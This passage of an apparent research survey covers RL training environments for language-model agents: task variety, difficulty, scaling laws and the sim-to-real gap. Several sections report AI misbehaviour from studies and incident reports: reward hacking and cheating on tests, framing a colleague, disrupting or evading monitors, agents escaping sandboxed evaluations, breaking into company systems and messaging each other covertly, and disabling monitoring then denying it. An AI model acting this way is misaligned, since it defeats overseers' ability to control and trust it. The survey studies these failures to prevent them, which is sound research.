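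Three groups have since tested the claim on open models. Golechha, Black and Bloom reproduced the study at the UK government's AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026). Yudelson and Ivanov also tested the claim, as did Jose and Stastny in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026).

| Study | Models | How they learned of the exploits | Wider misconduct |
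|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude | prompt or synthetic documents | strong in every evaluation |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | prompt, synthetic documents or both | in some evaluations and runs |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS 120B | trial and error | almost none |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | prompt, with or without documents | clear increase |

Average misconduct rates can hide large differences between tests. In one test, the model works as a trading assistant and can frame a human colleague for a legal violation, which would lead the firm to expand AI trading. One of Golechha and colleagues' Olmo 7B models framed the colleague in 65% of attempts. The same model tried to disrupt a monitoring system in 4% of attempts and gave misaligned answers to 2.5% of a set of general questions.

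Jose and Stastny provide the best evidence about what causes the increase in misalignment. They made the tests for 103 programming problems incorrect, so that an honest solution could not pass. Only the models that learned to cheat became more misaligned. Training in a repaired version of the environment also prevented the increase.

They then tried inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable in this case. The models still cheated, but they were only about as misaligned as models that had never learned to cheat. The exploits and rewards were the same in both conditions, so the rewards alone can't explain the wider misconduct, which seems to depend partly on how the model interprets cheating.

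The meaning a model attaches to reward hacking is hard to change before RL. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find and fix weaknesses. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after RL its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not seen the documents. Part of the difference existed before RL, because the documents had made the model more likely to disrupt monitoring. The result still held when Jose and Stastny excluded the test for disrupting monitoring.

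Yudelson and Ivanov's results are the main reason to doubt the third premise. Their models cheated often but scored close to zero on Anthropic's tests of misconduct, apart from a weakness that Kimi had before training. Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to provoke broader misalignment by adding a prompt partway through training that condemned reward hacking as evil. The models soon went back to cheating, without becoming more misaligned in other ways. Both models could become broadly misaligned, and did so after SFT on bad examples.

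One possible explanation is that their models had to discover the exploits, while the other groups described them in advance. A description may lead the model to treat many different tricks as one kind of bad behaviour. The variety of exploits may also matter, but the researchers disagree about its effect. Golechha and colleagues suspect that more variety would increase misalignment, because memorising each trick would no longer be enough. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that it might reduce misalignment, because the agent learns separate strategies rather than a view of itself as a cheater. Nobody has varied only the variety of exploits, and the groups also used different models and training settings.

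Each premise of the argument is therefore less well supported than the one before. Agents learn exploits, and the habit partly carries over to similar tasks. Wider misconduct is a real possibility, but it depends on conditions that researchers can't yet predict.

### Penalties, screening and inoculation prompting

*Steering RL Training* uses its `run_tests` environment to compare ways of preventing cheating without removing the exploit. Two of the methods need a monitor that flags suspicious rollouts. The penalty method subtracts reward from flagged rollouts, while the screening method removes them from the update, so the model learns nothing from them.

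With a perfect monitor, the penalty kept cheating at about 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. Screening was slightly less effective because it removed only rollouts that passed by cheating. If the model solved a problem and also replaced the test function, the rollout stayed in the training data, so training continued to reinforce the replacement. Both methods also produced models that programmed better than those trained in an environment with no exploit, for reasons that remain unclear.

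The difference was larger with imperfect monitors. A judge model was right only about half the time during training, although it caught around 85% to 95% of the cheating. Penalties based on its judgments still protected against cheating, but with screening, cheating took over in two of three runs. False alarms discourage good work when they lead to penalties, and leave fewer rollouts to learn from when they are used for screening. Agents trained with less accurate monitors were worse at programming, and penalties did slightly more damage than screening at the same accuracy.

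Harder tasks also need larger penalties. Suppose passing earns a reward of 1, the penalty is also 1, and the monitor catches 90% of exploits with no false alarms. The exploit's average reward falls from 1 to 0.1, which is less than honest work earns if it passes 30% of the time but more than it earns if it passes 5% of the time. *Steering RL Training* describes one run in which cheating spread because the penalties were too small on average.

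Agents may also learn to evade the monitor. In runs where cheating became dominant, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during training. In one of them, the model began writing unusually long answers, which the judge handled badly. Such runs were too few to establish that the model had learned to avoid detection.

Inoculation prompting gave only modest protection in this benchmark. After the prompt was removed, some models rarely cheated, while others cheated almost all the time. This is consistent with Jose and Stastny's results, because they measured other misconduct, not whether the model kept cheating. But Golechha and colleagues looked for a reduction in other misconduct and found no clear one. In their experiment with Olmo 7B, misconduct rates were highest with inoculation prompts.

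A builder who can get an accurate monitor has good reason to prefer penalties to inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting seems better suited as a backup for exploits that nobody has found, though it doesn't stop the agent from learning them.

### Environments with planted exploits

Measuring cheating usually requires a person or a model to read the rollouts. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by planting exploits whose use a program can detect. Agents play text games with access to a simulated file system, which might include a file containing the solution to a puzzle. Reading that file counts as a hack. Other planted exploits include a bug in the game's code and a file that lets the agent change what its opponent sees.

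Across 12 models, the average hack rate was 17.2%, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Most models cheated more as the games got harder. In a separate experiment, three models played ten word games in a row and remembered the earlier ones. They often needed several games to discover the hidden solution, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. The models' weights didn't change during these games, so an early exploit can shape the rest of a long rollout even before training reinforces it.

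*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* applies the method to 89 command-line tasks. Each contains an `admin` folder with the reference solution and the tests, and software records any access to these files. Roth and colleagues varied how much the prompt revealed. With no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of tasks. This fell to 15.9% with a general warning about exploits, 5.7% with a warning about leaked information, and zero when the prompt said not to open solutions or tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files more often with the general warning (59.8%) than with no warning (47.7%), and still opened them in 16.3% of tasks when the prompt forbade it.

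The figures from rollouts without a warning are open to dispute, because the folder's readme file explains what the folder contains but doesn't forbid reading it. In one of these rollouts, Claude Opus 5 read the reference solution, told the user and offered to redo the work without it. Reading the solution was a poor way to take the test, but the model didn't deceive the user. The figures from rollouts with explicit instructions are better evidence of misconduct. They are also lower bounds, because the software misses any exploit that the builders didn't plant.

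These environments test models after training, but planted exploits could also be useful during training. EleutherAI proposes placing easily hackable problems in an evaluation set as an early warning. A builder could also penalise agents for using planted exploits, because the detector identifies their use almost perfectly. However, the agent might learn only to avoid folders called `admin`, rather than to avoid exploits in general.

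### When damage costs nothing

Because a reset undoes any damage, the damage affects training only if the verifier lowers the reward for it. If the verifier doesn't, carelessness can spread as an exploit does. In the invoice task, suppose that careful rollouts use up turns by listing /archive first, so they pass 30% of the time and careless ones pass 35%. In the simple growth model, careless rollouts would rise from half of the total to 90% in 44 updates. Now suppose that a fifth of the passing careless rollouts have destroyed a file, and the verifier starts to fail them. The careless pass rate falls to 28%, so careful work spreads instead.

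OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a similar remedy. OpenAI had noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during a rollout. It therefore added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during RL, and rewarded the agent for not reverting them. The card doesn't explain the original behaviour, but one possible cause is that in an environment where nobody else edits the files, the agent has no reason to learn that an unexpected change may be somebody's work.

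Later models still take destructive actions. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, which reports a rate of 0.019% for such actions in internal simulations, compared with 0.003% for GPT-5.5. The card attributes this to overeagerness and a tendency to treat anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. That explanation is consistent with training in which damage went unpenalised, but the card does not trace the behaviour to particular environments.

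Penalising damage can make an agent avoid work. According to AI Beat's *the agent learns to dodge* (2026), a secondhand account, the coding company Cursor penalised its agent for unwanted edits. The agent began to ask more clarifying questions and edit much less, since it could not be penalised for code it never wrote. A verifier therefore has to reward completed work as well as penalise damage.

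An environment can also fail to penalize persistence. If stopping earns a reward of 0 and continuing earns 0 or occasionally 1, the agent never gains by giving up, even on an impossible task. OpenAI considers persistence one cause of an incident in July 2026, when its models escaped from isolated cybersecurity evaluations and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. During the incident, 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves were among these 198.

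OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they communicated through a server that supplied software packages. An agent could write files to the server, and other agents could read those files later. The first note left this way dates from a training run in May. Resetting each agent's sandbox doesn't keep agents apart if they can leave information in a shared service that nobody resets.

OpenAI also says that cheating reinforced in training may have contributed, and believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of training agents to work together. These conclusions come from reading past rollouts, not from an experiment that removed one cause at a time. The company is now adding graders that reward an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. By contrast, the format reward in the AWM environments penalised agents for declining.

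An earlier internal model had also taken unwanted actions during long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says persistence gave the model more opportunities for such actions. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, goes further and blames training the model not to give up. These explanations differ because an agent that works longer has more chances to do harm even if it has learned no bad habit.

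The causes of two incidents in October 2026 are even less clear. One agent switched off automatic security alerts, and another removed a program's monitoring and then denied doing so. Both had treated routine instructions as permission. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet. These cases are therefore not evidence for any particular flaw in the training environments.

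### When the agent can tell that the world is artificial

Training changes an agent's policy π(a | h) through the histories that occur in training. If those histories contain signs of an artificial world, such as a shop with seven products or a customer who never makes a typing mistake, the agent can learn behaviour that depends on them. It might cheat only in artificial worlds, which would waste training but do little harm elsewhere. It would be much worse if the agent learned to behave well only when it expects a test, which might also happen.

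Inoculation prompting relies on the same effect. The prompt tells the agent that cheating is acceptable in the training environment, in the hope that it won't cheat when the prompt is absent. This can fail, because some models in *Steering RL Training* kept cheating without the prompt.

Some agents reason explicitly about how their work will be graded, which OpenAI calls metagaming. In the July incident, most agents already had the answer the evaluation required. Some continued to attack Hugging Face's systems because they had read online that the grader also checked how an agent found the answer. OpenAI's own grader had no such check. An agent that reasons about its grader can therefore do damage even when the damage brings it no reward.

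After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during these cybersecurity tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran in the ordinary ChatGPT harness with its system prompt. The agent may have recognised a real product or followed the safety instructions in the prompt, and the comparison can't separate these explanations.

The same problem affects claims of improvement. According to *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical essay, compliance with misaligned instructions on a message board fell from 52% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The essay argues that the largest improvements came in tests resembling the July incident, while more realistic environments still showed comparable misalignment. Astra may have recognised the tests, or its training may have covered those situations better. OpenAI's *GPT-6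 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that not observing failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

Golechha and colleagues tested recognition more directly by changing only the start of the system prompt. They took an Olmo 32B model that had learned to cheat and told it, in various ways, that it was being evaluated. This reduced misconduct more than neutral sentences or instructions to behave ethically did. In the test about disrupting a monitoring system, every answer in which the model reasoned explicitly about being tested was aligned. But the effects were small, and the sentences about evaluation slightly increased misconduct in a second model that had not learned to cheat.

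## Which worlds and tasks the agent trains on: variety, difficulty and clutter

Training can teach an agent only about the situations it includes, however good the verifiers are. A builder with a fixed budget therefore has to decide whether to spend it on new apps, more tasks for the existing apps, or fuller databases in which the right record is harder to find.

Szot and colleagues at Apple have studied this choice in the most detail. They generated 458,752 tasks with their SynthAPI pipeline and trained 849 models on different selections of them.

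### SynthAPI's four controls

The pipeline lets the builder set four quantities separately:

| Control | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | apps, each with its own tools and database structure | a shopping app, a music app |
| T | instructions per app | "buy a red mug", "return my last order" |
| S | starting databases per instruction | the same request with different products and addresses |
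| D | batches of data in each starting database | more orders, more mugs that look similar |

A task is an instruction with one starting database, so the number of tasks is N = A × T × S. Increasing D adds records to the database without adding tasks. At D = 1, the database contains the records the task needs and a few irrelevant ones, with a median of 59 rows. Each further batch adds plausible distractors, mostly connected to the same user.

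The full collection has 64 apps with 10,472 tools. GLM-5.2 attempted each task up to four times, and its first successful rollout became the training example. Szot and colleagues then used SFT to train Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

They scored each model on AppWorld and on four SynthAPI apps kept out of training. On their scale, 0 is the untrained model's success rate and 1 is the best result any trained model achieved, so a model can score 1 without solving every task.

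### When new apps are worth more than new tasks

The best number of apps depended on the number of training tasks. With the 9-billion-parameter model, 8 apps gave the best results at 64 to 512 tasks, and 64 apps were clearly best at 4,096 tasks or more. The other model sizes showed the same trend.

A builder with 512 tasks can use 64 instructions in each of 8 apps or 8 in each of 64. Szot and colleagues suggest that concentrating tasks in fewer apps brings faster gains at first. With larger budgets, another task in a familiar app adds less than a task in a new one. Even at 1,024 instructions per app, the tasks used a median of only 51% of an app's tools, so the smaller gains aren't because the tasks had exhausted the apps.

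The evidence is thinner for small numbers of tasks. Every run had at least eight instructions per app, so the smallest run with 64 apps had 512 tasks. Below 512 tasks, runs with 8 apps were compared only with runs that had intermediate numbers of apps.

The best number of databases per instruction followed a similar pattern. It was one for up to 512 tasks, two from there to 4,096, and four beyond that. With many tasks, reusing an instruction with new data therefore worked better than writing another instruction.

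Distractors also helped most at large budgets, where D = 4 was well ahead of D = 1 and D = 2. However, the test favoured cluttered training, because Szot and colleagues generated the held-out SynthAPI tasks at the highest data setting and AppWorld's database is also very large. The result is good evidence for training with clutter if the real system is cluttered, but weaker evidence that clutter helps in general.

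The pattern for apps partly reappeared in the SimSAT rollouts, where a language model simulated the tools. Training on 32 apps generally gave worse results than training on 8 or 16 with up to 512 tasks, but better results than 16 with 1,024 tasks. The crossover is therefore not unique to SynthAPI, although these task budgets were small.

### The scaling law

Szot and colleagues summarise the results in a formula that predicts a model's score P from the four controls:

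P = σ(c₀ + c_A · log₂(A·S·D)) × σ(b₀ + b_T · log₂ T)^ν

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The formula multiplies a ceiling by the share of that ceiling the model reaches:

- **The ceiling** is σ(c₀ + c_A · log₂(A·S·D)). It rises with the number of apps, databases and data batches. c₀ sets its starting level, and c_A sets how much each doubling raises it.
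- **The share reached** is σ(b₀ + b_T · log₂ T)^ν. It rises towards 1 with the number of instructions per app. b₀ sets where it starts, b_T sets how fast it rises, and ν adjusts the shape of the curve.

For the 9-billion-parameter model, the fitted values are c₀ = −0.25, c_A = 0.236, b₀ = −0.41, b_T = 0.495 and ν = 1.46. With S = 1 and D = 2, they give these predictions:

| Tasks | Apps × instructions | Ceiling | Share reached | Predicted score |
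|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 × 64 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 512 | 64 × 8 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 4,096 | 8 × 512 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| 4,096 | 64 × 64 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

The model trained with 8 apps is already close to its ceiling at 512 tasks, so training it on eight times as many adds only 0.05. With 64 apps, the same increase adds 0.20.

The formula gives apps, databases and distractors a single shared coefficient, so doubling any of them raises the ceiling by the same amount. Szot and colleagues assumed this when they chose the formula. The assumption matters to a builder because a new app needs code for a median of 144 tools, while another batch of distractors needs only new records.

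To test the law, they fitted it without the quarter of runs that used the most computation, then predicted the scores of those runs. Some of the held-out runs used 16 times as much computation as any run in the fit. The average error was 0.0285 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.1706 for a law that used only the number of tasks. The simpler law predicts the same score for every mix of 4,096 tasks, so it was bound to do badly if the mix mattered at all. The full law's small error is therefore more impressive than its advantage over the simpler law.

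The law is still better suited to prediction than to explanation. The fitted ν is 20 for the smallest model and 0.05 for the largest, so it is hard to infer anything about learning from it. c_A is more stable, ranging from 0.18 to 0.39.

### Two recipes with the same number of tasks

Szot and colleagues also compared two sets of 32,768 tasks each. The narrow set had 32 apps, 1,024 instructions per app, one database per instruction and D = 2. The varied set had 64 apps, 128 instructions per app, four databases per instruction and D = 4. The table gives success rates (%). ASTRA-Bench tests assistants that work with a user's personal data.

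| Benchmark | 4B, narrow | 4B, varied | 9B, narrow | 9B, varied | 27B, narrow | 27B, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, challenge | 38.4 | 45.0 | 53.0 | 56.2 | 73.8 | 74.1 |
| ASTRA-Bench | 71.1 | 72.3 | 74.2 | 75.5 | 77.3 | 79.3 |
| BFCL, multi-turn | 44.9 | 48.8 | 47.5 | 49.9 | 59.6 | 61.5 |
| New SynthAPI apps | 51.3 | 56.0 | 56.0 | 63.0 | 64.0 | 68.0 |

The varied recipe scored higher in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 3.2 points. But training on either recipe usually mattered much more than which one was used. On AppWorld, the narrow recipe raised the 4B model from 14.7% to 38.4%, and the varied recipe added another 6.6 points. On ASTRA-Bench, both recipes left the 27B model slightly below its untrained score of 80.2%. The recipes differ in all four controls, so the comparison can't show which change helped.

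The main limitation is that Szot and colleagues trained only with SFT, because running RL for every mix would have taken too much compute. In SFT, the model trains on a successful rollout for every task, even one it could never have solved. In RL, it would learn nothing from a database so cluttered that every attempt fails. SFT also used one rollout per task, so new experience could come only from new tasks, whereas RL produces many different attempts at the same task. The crossovers could therefore come at very different budgets under RL.

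### Does variety help in reinforcement learning?

Wang and colleagues trained a 4B model with GRPO on 10, 100 and 526 of their AWM environments. Training on 10 environments made the model much worse, while 100 gave large gains and 526 gave further ones. They think the model overfitted to the 10 environments.

The model may have overfitted to the tasks instead. The 526 environments contained 3,315 tasks, so 10 environments would have about 63 tasks at the same average. Training drew 64 tasks at each of up to 96 steps, or at most 6,144. Over a full run, the model would practise each task about 97 times with 10 environments and fewer than twice with 526. More tasks in the same 10 environments might have prevented much of the harm.

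Tu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleEnv*, avoided this problem by keeping the number of tasks at 1,024 and spreading them over 2, 4, 8 or 16 generated domains, such as job seeking and pet care, each with about 50 tools. They trained models with GRPO and tested them on two benchmarks from other domains, τ²-Bench and VitaBench, which covers food delivery, in-store services and travel booking. The share of tasks the models solved at least once in four attempts rose each time the number of domains doubled, including from 8 to 16.

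Even the models trained on two domains did better than the untrained ones, so training on a small number of environments is not harmful in itself. This makes repetition a more likely explanation of the AWM result, but the comparison is not conclusive because the models and environments also differed.

Most of the benefit may come from the first few domains. On VitaBench, the untrained 8B model solved 9.8% of tasks on average. Two models, each trained on four domains, solved 13.8% and 13.3%, and the main model, trained on all 16, solved 15.0%. Both sets of four domains include job seeking, so they are not quite independent tests, although the paper describes them as non-overlapping. Tu and colleagues also conclude that variety matters more than the number of tasks, but their experiment on domains kept the number of tasks fixed.

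*DIVE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied both. Its pipeline calls real tools first and then writes a question that the results answer, so every task should be solvable with its tools. The pipeline uses 373 tools for general search and computation, finance, biology, medicine and academic research. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 12,000 tasks from several domains gave better results on unfamiliar benchmarks than SFT on 48,000 tasks that used only web search and browsing.

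Chen and colleagues found that adding tools from other fields produced larger gains than only varying which finance tools each task offered, and that those gains took longer to level off. Some of the advantage may come from the added tools' relevance to the benchmarks, which include finance and medicine, rather than from their variety.

Chen and colleagues also report that RL increases the benefit of variety. RL after SFT added 4.6 points for models trained on one domain and 5.6 points for those trained on four. But the four-domain models also had four times as many tasks in both stages, so the extra point can't be attributed to variety alone.

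DIVE's tools are stateless, yet training with them helped in stateful environments. After SFT and RL, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 38.4% to 57.3% on MedAgentBench, which uses hospital records, and from 10.8% to 18.3% on SWE-bench Verified. WebExplorer-8B, which started from the same model but trained only on web research, scored 17.8% on MedAgentBench, less than half of Qwen3-8B's original score. Training on a narrow set of tasks can evidently damage skills that those tasks don't use.

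### The case for one detailed world

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) focus on a single company in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*. They have a commercial interest in the result because they work for Surge, a data company that Barber and Denain list as a seller of RL environments.

Corecraft simulates customer support at a fictional online shop for computer parts. It has 23 tools and more than 2,500 records of 14 types, including orders, warranties and promotions. To answer one customer, the agent may have to connect an order with the product's warranty, its compatibility with other parts and a current promotion. Experts wrote the tasks and a list of criteria for each.

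The data is deliberately untidy. Some timestamps conflict, some records are incomplete, and searches return at most ten results without indicating that there are more. When a task asked for all of a product's orders in November, GPT-5.2 received ten orders, going back only to 18 November, and treated them as the complete list. An agent trained where searches always return everything would have no reason to request a second page.

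Mehta and colleagues used GRPO to train GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model, for one pass over 1,000 tasks, with 16 rollouts per task. A judge model checked the agent's final response, and the reward was the share of criteria the response met. In the reported Corecraft scores, a task passes only if the response meets every criterion. Toolathlon has 108 long tasks in 32 applications.

| Test | Before training | After training |
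|---|---|---|
| 150 held-out Corecraft tasks | 25.37% | 36.76% |
| BFCL, parallel calls | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| BFCL, simple calls | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| τ²-Bench, retail | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The agent also became more consistent, solving 19 Toolathlon tasks in all three runs, up from 10. It improved on tasks with little resemblance to customer support, but remained weak at monitoring systems and at using the note-taking app Notion.

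These results show that training in one company can improve an agent's performance elsewhere. Mehta and colleagues credit the quality, diversity and realism of the environment, but they didn't train in any other environment for comparison. After training with many simple tools, DIVE's 8B model gained 7.4 points on Toolathlon, slightly more than GLM 4.6's 6.8. The models started from such different levels that we can't rank the methods by their gains, but expert detail is clearly not the only way to improve on that benchmark.

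Corecraft's approach doesn't contradict SynthAPI either. Corecraft's 1,000 tasks fall between the task budget where 8 apps did best and the one where 64 did, though SynthAPI never tested using just one app.

Cost is a stronger objection. 1,000 expert-written tasks would cost between $200,000 and $2 million at the prices Barber and Denain's interviewees reported, compared with about $57 for the same number of AWM tasks. A buyer needs to know what the expert-written tasks add over the AWM tasks, not just that they work.

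### How to separate variety from quality

Task quality matters at least in the basic sense that tasks have to work. Tu and colleagues trained one model on tasks whose tools and data they had checked by running them, and another on unchecked tasks. Averaged over the three parts of τ²-Bench, the untrained model scored 30.1%, the model trained on unchecked tasks 32.5%, and the model trained on checked tasks 38.5%. The checks were automatic, so the improvement is weak evidence about the value of experts.

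A better experiment would vary the number of companies and their quality independently:

| | One company | Twenty companies |
|---|---|---|
| Built by experts | 1,000 tasks | 50 tasks in each |
| Generated by a model | 1,000 tasks | 50 tasks in each |

All four groups would use the same starting model, type of reward and number of rollouts. The tasks would also need similar pass rates, because otherwise the expert tasks might help just by being closer to the right difficulty. The one-company groups should be repeated with several companies, in case one happens to resemble the tests.

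If the expert-built groups won by the same margin in both columns, quality would help regardless of variety. If the generated tasks caught up when spread over 20 companies, variety could substitute for quality at a much lower cost. A builder could then repeat the comparison with equal spending instead of equal numbers of tasks.

Building 20 companies by hand would be expensive. A cheaper first step would be to keep Corecraft's company and weaken one feature at a time, by replacing the expert tasks with generated ones, simplifying the criteria or removing records. Experiments of this kind, which Mehta and colleagues suggest for future work, would show which aspects of quality matter, but not how quality compares with variety.

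### How hard the tasks should be

GRPO learns only from differences in reward, so a useful task is one the agent solves sometimes but not always. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts.

The two versions of the rule are closely related. If the agent solves a task 2% of the time, a group of eight rollouts has a 15% chance of containing at least one success. The chance rises to 73% with 64 rollouts and 92% with 128. Tasks at the lower limit are therefore useful only to a builder who can run many rollouts per task.

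The minimum pass rate also helps exclude impossible tasks. One founder would accept a task with a pass rate of zero only if another person had solved it without seeing the solution.

At the other end, one interviewee suggested dropping a task once its pass rate reached about 70%. One reason to do so is that the agent has less left to gain from the task, and a harder task could use the same computing time. Dropping it also limits repetition, which may have hurt the model trained on 10 AWM environments. GRPO doesn't require dropping the task, because at a 70% pass rate, 94% of groups of eight still contain both successes and failures, the same as at 30%.

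Builders often measure difficulty once, before training. Chen and colleagues had their model attempt each of 38,000 tasks eight times and kept the 3,200 that it solved between one and five times. Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of a task's true pass rate. On average, this filter would drop 85% of tasks with a true pass rate of 2%, although they meet the interviewees' minimum, and keep 45% of tasks with a rate of 70%. More attempts would sort the tasks better, but would take nearly as much compute as training on them.

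The length of the solution is a cheaper guide, but an unreliable one. Wang and colleagues had two models attempt AWM tasks and grouped the results by the number of tool calls required:

| Tool calls required | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 61.7% | 68.4% |
| 4–6 | 27.0% | 71.8% |
| 7–10 | 11.9% | 63.3% |
| 11 or more | 3.0% | 31.0% |

Tasks with seven to ten calls would be close to the retirement point for one model and hard for the other. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-5.1 sometimes refused to follow the system prompt, which may have lowered its scores. Either way, the builder has to measure difficulty with the model that will be trained.

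### Keeping tasks in the useful range

Tasks selected before training become less suitable as the agent improves, so a curriculum changes the tasks during training to keep them at a suitable difficulty. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described starting with a mixture of tasks that the agent solves 0%, 5% and 30% of the time, so that the hardest tasks become learnable later.

Suppose training multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. By the time one task's pass rate has risen from 30% to 70%, a task that started at 5% has reached 22%, and one that started at 0.5% has reached 2.7%. The hardest task becomes usable just as the easiest is ready to be dropped. But at its initial pass rate, the hardest task had a 73% chance of producing no successes in 64 rollouts, so a builder who discarded every unsolved task at the start would probably have lost it as a replacement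 for the easiest.

This works only if practice on one task helps with others, so another interviewee wanted tasks that build on shared skills. This limits how varied the tasks should be, because if every task came from a completely different world, learning the easy ones might do little to help the agent with the hard ones.

A generator can also match the difficulty of tasks to the agent's changing ability as training proceeds. *ASTRA* (2026), a paper on generating training environments, describes a system called GenEnv that does this by using its environment generator as the curriculum. SynthAPI's controls suggest one way to adjust difficulty, since a builder could add distractors to a task that has become too easy while keeping its instruction and verifier.

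Selecting tasks by pass rate can keep faulty tasks in training indefinitely. If a faulty verifier accepts 30% of attempts at random, the task stays in the useful range however much the agent learns. The curriculum drops sound tasks once their pass rate reaches 70%, so faulty ones make up a growing share of the training. A builder should therefore inspect any task whose pass rate stays the same while similar tasks become easier.

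## The gap between training environments and real systems

An agent can pass every task in its training environment and still fail in the system that the environment imitates. Robotics researchers have long faced this problem, because a robot that learns to walk in a physics simulator later meets real friction and slow motors. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, apply the robotics framework to language model agents. If ψ_s(π) is the score of a policy π in its training environment and ψ_r(π) is its score on the same measure in the real system, the sim-to-real gap is

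G(π) = ψ_s(π) − ψ_r(π)

A small gap between an agent's scores in training and in the real system does not by itself show that the agent is good, because an agent that fails every task in both has a gap of zero. Builders want a high score in the real system, and the gap shows how far they can trust the training score.

The framework traces the gap to four parts of the decision process:

| Part | In a typical training environment | In the real system | A remedy from robotics |
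|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | clear requests in English | typing errors, other languages, irrelevant text | vary what the agent sees |
| Actions | a few tools with distinct purposes | overlapping tools, some with the same name | block actions that are unsafe or can't work |
| Transitions | every call succeeds at once | time-outs and partial results | vary the responses, or learn a correction from real ones |
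| Reward | 1 for a completed task | delays and fees matter too | adjust the reward with real data |

Unfamiliar tool schemas and harnesses, and customers less polite than the simulated ones, are further examples of such differences.

An agent can understand a request and still fail because real systems differ from its training environment. Liu and colleagues cite tests in which users wrote in languages other than English while the tools expected English values. The models often chose the right tool but copied the user's words into its arguments. GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% in English to 28.5% in Chinese, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. All five models made more errors in Chinese than in Igbo, a language with far less text online, so poor comprehension is unlikely to be the main cause.

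### How small differences add up

Suppose an agent with fixed weights starts the same task in the training environment and in the real system, and runs for 40 steps in each. Suppose also that at every step, whatever happened before, the probability that the next state or what the agent sees differs between the two is at most 1%. Until the first difference, the agent has the same history in both, so it chooses its actions in the same way. The probability that all 40 steps match is therefore at least 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. If the same verifier scores both runs, the success rates can differ by at most about 33 percentage points.

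The table gives the same bound for other cases:

| Steps in the run | 0.1% difference per step | 1% per step | 5% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 40 | 4% | 33% | 87% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |

The actual loss can be much smaller, because a run that diverges can still succeed. Suppose the agent succeeds in 60% of its training runs and recovers from three quarters of the differences it meets. If differences are equally common in successful and failed runs, the loss is at most 0.33 × 0.6 × 0.25, or about 5 percentage points.

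Agents recover from some differences. *AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) disturbed the tasks of the phone benchmark AndroidWorld in several ways. Most agents' performance fell least when the phone delayed or dropped their taps. They tapped again when the screen didn't change as expected.

The bound also assumes a fixed policy, but training changes the policy and can raise the error rate. In the simulated household described earlier, the language model acting as the simulator accepted the command `put`, which the real game doesn't support. An untrained agent might use such a command in 1% of its steps. If the command is easier than the valid route, RL makes it more common. At 5% of steps, the bound for a 40-step run rises from 33% to 87%. Recovery also becomes less likely, because the agent now depends on the simulator's mistake to finish the task. Measuring the error rate on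 an untrained agent's rollouts therefore tends to underestimate the rate after training.

Agents may even look for such mistakes. Federico Cassano, who leads research on the coding company Cursor's Composer 2 model, says in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models sometimes notice that an environment is fake and try tricks to get more reward there. His remark is an anecdote, but it gives builders a reason to make environments realistic even where realism doesn't help the agent learn a skill.

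### Which differences hurt most

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan et al., 2026) tested 21 models with 22 kinds of disturbance, each tied to a failure documented in a bug report for common agent software or in a published study. In one bug report, a typo in the user's request ended up in the name of the tool the agent called, which crashed the program. In another, the software froze when two servers offered tools with the same name.

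| Disturbance | Kinds | Example | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy text | 4 | typing errors in the request | under 5 points |
| Confusing extra tools | 6 | a second tool with the same name | mostly 10 to 20 points |
| Tool errors | 6 | the first call times out | about 30 points |
| Misleading tool descriptions | 6 | a false hint about a tool's cost or speed | about 40 points |

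To test how a model handles tool errors, the software intercepts the model's first call and returns an error message. The model passes if its next call uses the correct tool and arguments. It fails if it gives up or makes a wrong call.

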